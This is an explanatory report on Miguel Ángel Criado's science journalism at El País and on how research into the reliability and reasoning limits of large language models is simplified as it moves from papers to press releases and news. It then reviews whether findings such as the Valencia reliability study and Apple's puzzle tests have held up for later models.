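# Miguel Ángel Criado's reporting in El País on what large language models can and cannot do

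## Who is Miguel Ángel Criado, and what has he written about language models?

Miguel Ángel Criado is a science journalist at El País, a Spanish daily newspaper. His confirmed articles cover subjects such as birds, dinosaurs and religion. None of them is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it is unknown which studies on the subject he chooses, which researchers he quotes and how he explains their results.

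### The signed articles

The confirmed articles come from García Landa, in *El País*, a list of pieces from the newspaper that forms part of a University of Zaragoza scholar's bibliography of literary theory and philology. Five carry Criado's name:

| Date | Headline | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 November 2017 | La lucha por sobrevivir al hombre | The struggle to survive humankind |
| 15 March 2018 | La ciencia se vuelve ídolo cultural pop | Science becomes a pop-culture idol |
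| 20 March 2019 | Cómo los hombres llegaron a Dios | How humans arrived at God |
| 18 November 2019 | Lo que el cambio climático les está haciendo a las aves | What climate change is doing to birds |
| 17 January 2020 | El asteroide sí mató a los dinosaurios | The asteroid did kill the dinosaurs |

The 2018 piece was probably part of El País's coverage of the death of the physicist Stephen Hawking. It appeared the day after the newspaper reported his death, on the page following an article about his work.

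The list doesn't give Criado's job title or the newspapers he worked for earlier. His role in Materia, the science section of El País, is also unconfirmed. The list labels a few pieces by Manuel Ansede, Nuño Domínguez and Cristina Gallardo as Materia, but none of Criado's five, though El País filed both of the 2019 articles under science on its website.

This report has confirmed no articles by Criado on language models, but there could be many. García Landa's list is a personal selection, so it cannot show that he has written none. Three of the five Criado articles in it link to press clippings kept by the University of Zaragoza, and the latest dates from almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For 2023 and 2024, the list has only about twenty entries by all writers, many of them on politics or the deaths of well-known people, and none of the headlines mention chatbots.

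### The terms, and an article without a byline

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by predicting and adding a little text at a time. A chatbot is a product that lets people talk with such a model. Likely text can still be false, and researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

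Scaling means making models more capable by increasing their size, training data and computing power. Researchers measure and compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They often publish their findings first as a preprint, a paper made public before other researchers have reviewed it for a journal.

How far these programs understand language is disputed, as Gomez Rodriguez (2025) notes in an overview of the technology, and there are also doubts about exactly how they work. The words used to describe them therefore matter. *Un vocabulari bàsic dels grans models del llenguatge*, which explains 25 terms from the field, points out that human-like expressions avoid the technical details and create inflated expectations. The term "hallucination", for example, is borrowed from human experience.

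It is also unclear whether Criado wrote *Breakthrough experiment succeeds in making a machine relate concepts as humans do*, an El País article about a study in the journal *Nature*. A University of Barcelona page lists the article without an author. Ansede, Domínguez, Javier Salas and Daniel Mediavilla have also written about science for the newspaper, so the subject alone doesn't show who wrote it.

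The study is probably the one that ICREA, a Catalan research institution, describes in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?* It introduced a method for teaching neural networks, the kind of program on which language models are built, to combine what they have already learned. In ICREA's example, a network that has learned the meaning of "twice" and is then given a new verb, "to tiktok", can immediately interpret "to tiktok twice".

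The El País summary emphasizes that tools such as ChatGPT might learn faster, more efficiently and more cheaply. Its headline compares the machine with people. Similarly, ICREA likens the network's learning to that of children, and *Nature*'s own commentary credited the network with a "human-like ability to generalize language".

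## How does a study of chatbots become a newspaper article in Spain?

A newspaper reporter covering a new study can usually draw on the paper, a university press release, comments from outside experts and other outlets' coverage. The wording changes from one source to the next, as it did with a study that a Valencia-led team published in *Nature* on 25 September 2024.

### From the paper to the press release

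*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT. It sorted their replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. A reply counted as avoidant if the model refused, admitted that it didn't know or produced text that didn't answer the question. The newer models got more questions right, but they also got more wrong because they avoided far fewer.

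Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and work around. A model can therefore become more accurate and less reliable at the same time. If it gets most sums right, people start to use it as a calculator and are unprepared when it gets an easy one wrong.

The paper's title says that these models "become less reliable", but in the abstract the researchers wrote only that the models "may have become less reliable". They also left the rise in correct answers out of the abstract, though they report it in the body of the paper as an expected result. So some of the simplification that people tend to blame on journalists was already in the paper.

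The university went further in its press release, Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024). The headline has no "may", and the text describes an "alarming" trend, a word that isn't in the abstract. The release puts the word in quotation marks but doesn't name anyone who used it.

The release does contain some qualifications. It says reliability has worsened "considering certain aspects", and Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, calls the models increasingly unreliable "from a human point of view". The headline omits that last phrase, which points to the paper's definition of reliability. The release mentions improvement only on difficult tasks, and says this makes the mismatch with human expectations worse.

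Another of the researchers explains, under a heading about the lack of a "safe zone", that models make mistakes even on simple tasks. In the paper, GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but the release omits this exception.

The press office also added material that makes the story easier for a reporter to tell. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the study, gives the memorable example of a model that solves PhD-level mathematical problems but gets a simple addition wrong. The paper's only mathematics benchmark, however, consisted of additions. The release also includes a failed prediction from 2022 by Ilya Sutskever, a famous co-founder of OpenAI, that the discrepancy might diminish over time.

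The most important addition is that, according to the release, the researchers found the same problems in two newer models that the paper doesn't cover, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers had excluded models with sophisticated reasoning techniques because such models might behave differently.

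The claim probably rests on a separate online document, in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe "dozens of anecdotal examples" of failures in recent models. These examples show that a model can still fail, but not how often it does. The release omits this distinction, so a reporter would have to check the paper to notice it. The Universitat Politècnica de València also distributed the release through EurekAlert, a service that passes research news to journalists.

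### What outside experts added

Spanish reporters had another source in Science Media Centre Spain, which collects scientists' comments on new research and offers them to the press. Its page on the study, *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), appeared at 17:00 on the day of publication with reactions from four Spanish academics. The short summary at the top follows the university's release almost phrase for phrase but omits the word "alarming".

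The comments are more useful than the summary, because three of the four experts raised limitations that the release had left out:

- Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, praised the study but doubted the choice of tasks. Anagrams, additions and geographical questions are particularly hard for language models, he said, and he didn't think many people use the models for them. He also regretted the absence of o1, which had been available for only two weeks.
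- Josep Curto, of the same university, called the paper rigorous and expected it to cause controversy. He pointed out that the people who took part weren't experts and that the newest models were missing. He added that a study like this is difficult to do without settling on a fixed set of models, given how often new ones appear.
- Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, complained that *Nature* had published the paper more than a year after receiving it. He thought the conclusions would probably hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which resemble their predecessors technically. He was less sure about o1.

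Haya had typed the paper's example prompts into a preview version of o1 and seen "a significant improvement" on problems that GPT-4 had failed. This finding and the press release can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Haya tried questions that an older model had got wrong, while the researchers collected cases that the newer one still got wrong. Neither exercise yields an error rate. A reporter with only the release would have written that o1 had the same problems, and one who relied on Haya might have written that it had gone a long way towards solving them.

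The fourth expert, Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid, said the conclusions confirmed what he already suspected, and he didn't discuss the method. His comment would make a good newspaper quotation, but it is weak evidence that the study is right.

The centre also asks its experts about conflicts of interest. Kaltenbrunner declared that he had none, and the other three hadn't responded.

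Agencia SINC, a Spanish science news agency, supplies expert opinion in a more finished form. In its article *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three Spanish specialists argue that apocalyptic talk about superintelligence hides more immediate problems, and they demand that developers bear direct legal responsibility. The agency publishes under a Creative Commons licence, so a newspaper that follows the terms can reuse its articles, including the agency's choice of experts as well as their opinions.

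### What the news reports made of it

All the confirmed news reports on the Valencia study are in English, and it is unknown whether El País covered it. The English reports still show what journalists can do with the same material, and their changes don't all go in the same direction.

*Nature*'s news story had the headline *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* (2024), which is much cruder than the paper's title. The story's opening, which Library Learning Space reproduces, also stresses that people aren't good at spotting the bad answers. But Hernández-Orallo explained the finding clearly to *Nature*. The models now answer almost everything, he said, "and that means more correct, but also more incorrect."

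This restored the half of the result missing from the abstract and the university's headline. The technology sites Engadget and SiliconANGLE repeated the quotation, in *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* and *Study* (2024). SiliconANGLE's headline also included both halves, saying that larger models improve but "answering more questions leads to more wrong answers". Its article credited the larger models with "more complex reasoning", although the researchers had left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques.

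Desmarais reported for the broadcaster Euronews, in *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, that accuracy on harder problems had improved. She also wrote that the researchers had tested the "latest versions" of the three model families, which was no longer true by the time the paper came out. She quoted "no apparent improvement" as describing the models in general, but in the paper the phrase refers only to the mismatch between how difficult people find a question and whether the model gets it right.

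A subtler change appears in several of these stories. Desmarais wrote that earlier models would say they couldn't find an answer or needed more information, and Engadget contrasted wrong answers with "I don't know". Readers will think that older chatbots acknowledged their limits, while newer ones answer with unwarranted confidence.

Zhou and colleagues found that when the early models avoided a question, they tended to produce text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than admit ignorance. When the newer models avoided a question, they were more likely to explain that they didn't know, though not consistently. The researchers called this a positive trend. Their abstract is easy to misunderstand in this way because it says early models "often avoid user questions".

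Other outlets strengthened the claim. Futurism called the errors lies, which implies an intention that the study didn't test for. Engadget added a "trickle-down effect of confident misinformation". The researchers had tested whether people recognize wrong answers, but not what people did with them afterwards.

### How Spanish newspapers covered ChatGPT

One study can show how wording changes, but not what Spanish newspapers usually publish about chatbots. Researchers examine that through content analysis, coding a sample of articles by fixed categories such as topic, tone or the sources quoted. Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos (2024), in *Periodismo e inteligencia artificial*, did this for eight national dailies. González-Arias and López-García (2023), in *Flujo de opinión en cinco diarios en los 100 primeros días*, examined statements of opinion in five newspapers. The linguist Andrés Ortega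 Garrido studied the vocabulary of El País alone, in a chapter of *IA, educación y medios de comunicación* (2024), edited by Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury.

| Study | Period | Whole sample | El País |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos | The last 20 texts on AI in each newspaper up to 1 June 2023 | 160 texts | 20 texts |
| González-Arias and López-García | 30 November 2022 to 9 March 2023 | 176 texts, 530 opinion statements | 47 texts, 106 statements |
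| Ortega Garrido | November 2022 to November 2023 | 40 texts | 40 texts |

All three describe the first wave of coverage after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their samples end at least ten months before the Valencia study came out. Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos thought reporting on AI would probably change as fast as the technology.

They judged about two-thirds of their 160 texts to be neutral. Another 16.2% set out both good and bad features, while openly critical and openly favourable texts made up 8.1% each. In El País, ten texts were neutral, four critical, two favourable and four mixed. El País had the most critical texts of the eight newspapers, but only one more than ABC. Only one researcher did the coding, so nobody checked whether a second reader would classify the texts the same way.

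A quarter of the texts cited business people, and about a fifth cited engineers, mathematicians or other researchers. More than a fifth (22.5%) named no source. Half dealt with possible uses of AI, and many others with legislation or jobs. Only 12 of the 160 cited a piece of research, so articles like the ones about the Valencia study were a small part of the coverage. Four of those 12 were in El País, more than in any other newspaper. Opinion pieces were much more common there, making up nine of its 20 texts.

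González-Arias and López-García found more negative coverage. Of the opinion statements they collected, 22.9% concerned the need to regulate AI, 21.7% ChatGPT's limitations, and 18.6% its capabilities. They concluded that the newspapers were rather distrustful of ChatGPT. This is compatible with the finding that most articles were neutral, because Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos rated whole articles, whereas González-Arias and López-García counted only opinions and excluded purely descriptive passages.

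El País differed from the average. Capabilities came first there, with 25% of the statements, ahead of limitations (17.7%) and regulation (16.7%). The newspapers also relied on different people:

| Whose opinion | El País | El Mundo | All five newspapers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The author of the article | 50.5% | 22.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish researchers | 20.4% | 15.2% | 24.2% |
| Foreign researchers | 5.4% | 40.4% | 13.9% |
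| Technology companies | 16.1% | 3.0% | 12.3% |

González-Arias and López-García take the first figure as a sign that El País's journalists felt confident about the subject and that the newspaper probably had staff who specialized in technology. But their category of authors includes columnists and invited specialists, so the figure doesn't show that reporters at El País put their own opinions into news stories.

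The sample also has a problem. To give each newspaper equal weight, the researchers took the first 106 opinion statements from each, because that was all they could find in infoLibre's 12 texts. That is about nine per text. At the same rate, roughly a dozen of El País's 47 texts would have filled its quota. If the researchers went through the texts in date order, the figures for El País mostly describe the first weeks.

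Ortega Garrido looked for keywords, words that occur much more often in a sample than in Spanish generally. The ones he selected included "cybersecurity" (20 occurrences), "automation" (15), "disinformation" (9) and "bias" (8). He concluded that El País had focused mainly on problems and threats, especially in security and employment, but had also given some attention to the advantages.

The general direction is plausible, but several of his examples are weak. "Superintelligence", "threat to humanity" and "existential threat" occur only twice each in about 40,000 words. He also describes his 40 texts as practically everything El País published about ChatGPT in its first year, but González-Arias and López-García found 47 in the first 100 days. They counted any text containing the word "ChatGPT", and he may have used a narrower definition, but his collection is probably still far from complete.

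None of the three studies gives results for individual journalists. An average for El País combines reporters, columnists, interviewers and guest writers, any of whom could be far from that average. The five El País articles that Ortega Garrido cites are by five different people, none of them Criado. The figures therefore can't show whether he quotes outside experts or how critical he is of chatbots. Finding out would require analysing his own articles on the subject.

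## Have findings about chatbots' limits held up?

The findings have mostly held up as measurements of particular models. The broader claims that people drew from them have held up less well, especially the claim that language models cannot reason, which is hard to defend after the mathematical results AI produced in 2026.

The four studies discussed here have been widely reported, but Criado is not known to have covered any of them. For each study, the questions are whether the result was sound for the models tested, whether it held for later ones, and whether it holds now.

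### More right answers and more wrong ones

The Valencia study by Zhou and colleagues covered three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, which came from an open scientific project. The main result, more right answers and more wrong ones, sounds contradictory until you count the avoided questions. These figures are invented to show how it works:

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Incorrect | Avoided | Share of answers that are wrong |
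| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Newer model | 65 | 30 | 5 | 32% |

The newer model gives 25 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones, because it avoids only 5 questions instead of 40. Each of its answers is slightly less likely to be wrong, but a user who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones now receives 30 wrong answers instead of 20.

For the same reason, a "hallucination rate" means little unless you know what it is a percentage of. In this example, the rate rose from 20% to 30% as a share of questions but fell from 33% to 32% as a share of answers.

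The result seems sound for the models tested, since the pattern was similar across all three families. The Universitat Politècnica de València also reported two findings that make the wrong answers more serious. The models didn't avoid more questions as the tasks got harder, which people tend to do. And people often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions, even though they could reply "I'm not sure". Careful phrasing didn't reliably prevent mistakes either, because prompts that worked well on complex tasks could produce errors on simple ones.

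It is less clear whether the result held for later models. The study's models date from 2023, and the evidence about o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is examples rather than rates. Haya, one of the experts who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, expected o1 to differ because OpenAI had designed its new training method for the types of problems in the study's tests. The title's phrase "become less reliable" therefore describes a trend up to 2023. Showing that the trend continued to 2026 would require counting all three kinds of reply again with newer models.

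The more recent *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* has a narrower scope, testing models on multiple-choice questions in a single subject. The models answered almost all the questions correctly, and different models made the same mistakes on the hardest ones. Many of these concerned probability or scientific knowledge that is still changing, where a user might expect trouble, which would make the errors more predictable than those in the Valencia study. But the results don't show how often a chatbot would decline an open question or invent an answer. How often current models do either on the Valencia team's tasks is unknown.

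### Simple sentences and psychology tests

In a 2024 study, Vittoria Dentella, Evelina Leivada and colleagues asked 400 people and seven models simple comprehension questions about short texts. The people did better than the models, which as a group scored at about chance level and often gave different answers when the researchers repeated a question.

An average over seven models can hide large differences, as a related experiment on grammar suggests. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, researchers asked three chatbots whether sentences were grammatical. ChatGPT-4, the largest, did significantly better than ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. Size made little difference between the two smaller models, and ChatGPT-3.5 got worse with repetition.

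The researchers concluded that larger models still don't comprehend language as well as people do. But judging grammar is different from understanding a text, and all three chatbots are now old. The improvement in ChatGPT-4 is a reason to doubt that the 2024 average describes today's models, but the only way to find out is to ask them the same questions.

The study in *Royal Society Open Science*, by Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi, used tests that psychologists developed to study human reasoning and its biases. The seven models often reasoned badly, but in ways that differed from typical human mistakes. They also gave different answers when asked the same question again.

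Tests like these are hard to reuse because well-known problems and their solutions are probably in the models' training data, so a newer model might repeat the answer from that data. Curto made a similar point to Science Media Centre Spain about benchmarks in general, and recommended one designed to avoid the problem.

Models were still inconsistent in later work. In *Beyond accuracy*, researchers used twelve models to automate medical assessment and ran each one three times. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another. A test with only one run would have ranked some of these among the best. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observed a somewhat different problem, in which models changed their answers rather than failing to finish, but in both cases one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

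### Apple's puzzles

The most disputed of the four studies came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. They distrusted ordinary mathematics benchmarks, partly because models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics exam than on the 2024 edition, even though people did better on the 2025 one. That suggested the models might have seen the older questions in training.

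There were four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue pieces in a row that has one empty space.
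- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a required pattern.

The researchers tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 times at each puzzle size. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with versions that don't reason at length before answering. Those versions did as well or better on easy puzzles and worse on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds.

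On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Length wasn't the only difficulty, since Claude solved the 31-move version with five disks almost every time but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles were rare in the training data.

Two other results looked even worse for the models. Near the point of collapse, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for much more. They also failed at about the same point when the researchers gave them the method for solving the puzzle and they only had to follow it.

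In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment was at fault. Lawsen credited most of the writing to Claude Opus, an AI model.

One objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the Apple team had tested such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. In a revised version of the paper, the team restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They replied that the main finding still held, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

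Another objection was that a solution to a large Tower of Hanoi may not fit within a model's output limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the list too long. But Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. At that rate, a solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000.

Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that the models were choosing to stop early. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first failure typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

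A third possibility is that small errors add up over long answers. This accounts for some of the decline, but probably not all of it. If a model solves five disks 95% of the time and its error rate per move stays the same, it should solve eight disks about 66% of the time. Yet almost none of the eight-disk solutions Claude tried in its reasoning were correct, so errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. The Apple team also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

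Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and their answers were very accurate. The test was small, as Lawsen admitted, but it suggests that the models could write the method as a program even though they couldn't carry it out step by step. It doesn't show that they could have discovered the method, because standard solutions are probably in their training data.

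### What happened with later models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little difficulty with two-person boats, the size Apple had used in the three-pair puzzle that the models it tested failed to solve. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

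Gemini still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ruled out output limits by asking for only a few moves at a time. Two copies of the model working together ran into trouble from four disks, often moving back and forth without reaching the solution. Apple was therefore right that there was a real weakness in Tower of Hanoi, although Lawsen was right about the largest River Crossing puzzles.

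Other models had the same weakness. According to *BeyondBench* (2025), most open models could solve Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. GPT-5 scored about 72% on the benchmark's hard problems.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in performance, but at different points. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved logic problems up to level six, while most of the others failed from level three. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the Rubik's Cube at level six.

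These results don't support the idea of one level of difficulty beyond which models stop reasoning. They may also exaggerate some failures, because Utsho and colleagues rejected any answer with a formatting mistake and counted any answer that didn't fit within the token budget as a collapse. Part of Lawsen's objection therefore still applies.

The clearest evidence on more recent models comes from Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They generated long logical formulas at random, so that a model was extremely unlikely to have seen them. The model received the first part of a formula and 32 new examples, and had to work out the next term from 220 possible answers. To do that, it first had to calculate and remove the effect of all the earlier terms.

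| Earlier terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, both models scored close to chance at the greatest depth. When they could write and run code, they were almost always right. Sol's success rate with code was 88% even if the four attempts that ended in server errors count as failures.

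Koplow and colleagues also tested two smaller models to see whether writing a program was enough. They let each model solve one step with code, left the successful program in the conversation and then took away the ability to run it. On the next step the models did no better than chance, so the benefit came from having a computer carry out the calculation.

Much newer models can therefore still collapse like the ones Apple tested, at least when they have to do a long calculation without tools. But many chatbots can now run code, so a test that doesn't let them may be a poor guide to what a user would get.

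Besides using code, another remedy is to split a task into small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models complete a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which received only the information needed for that step. Several copies answered independently, and the system accepted a move once it was a set number of votes ahead of any other. It also discarded answers whose form suggested an error, such as those in the wrong format.

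Voting greatly reduces errors. Suppose each answer has a 99% chance of being right and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. If the winning move must be four votes ahead, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies roughly one wrong move in 100 million. Without voting, the same model would be expected to fail after about 100 moves. Relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough. However, the researchers had decided in advance how to divide the task, so the result shows that models can reliably carry out a long plan but doesn't show that they can devise one.

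### Can language models reason?

Some readers took Apple's result as proof that chatbots can't reason. In a Spanish course for teachers, Serrano Larraz (2026) describes what appears to be the same study and tells teachers to help their pupils understand that AI, at least in its current state, cannot carry out the reasoning we associate with intelligence. The study doesn't support such a general statement. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", and the models they tested were about a year old when the course appeared.

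The strongest evidence against the general claim comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript announcing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to the manuscript, solutions to the equations that describe how fluids move can break down in finite time. A model could not have copied such an argument from its training data, because the problem was still unsolved. Koplow and colleagues cite the manuscript as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to go beyond what they learned in training, even though models failed without tools in their own experiment.

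The two results are compatible, since a person can discover a proof and still lose their place in a list of 1,000 moves. One proof also doesn't show how often a model reasons correctly, so it can't replace measurements like Apple's.

The newer results do contradict two of the Apple team's expectations. The team suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also defended their ban on tools by asking how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Opus 4.8 got none of 100 answers right on its own at the greatest depth, and 49 of 50 with code it wrote itself.
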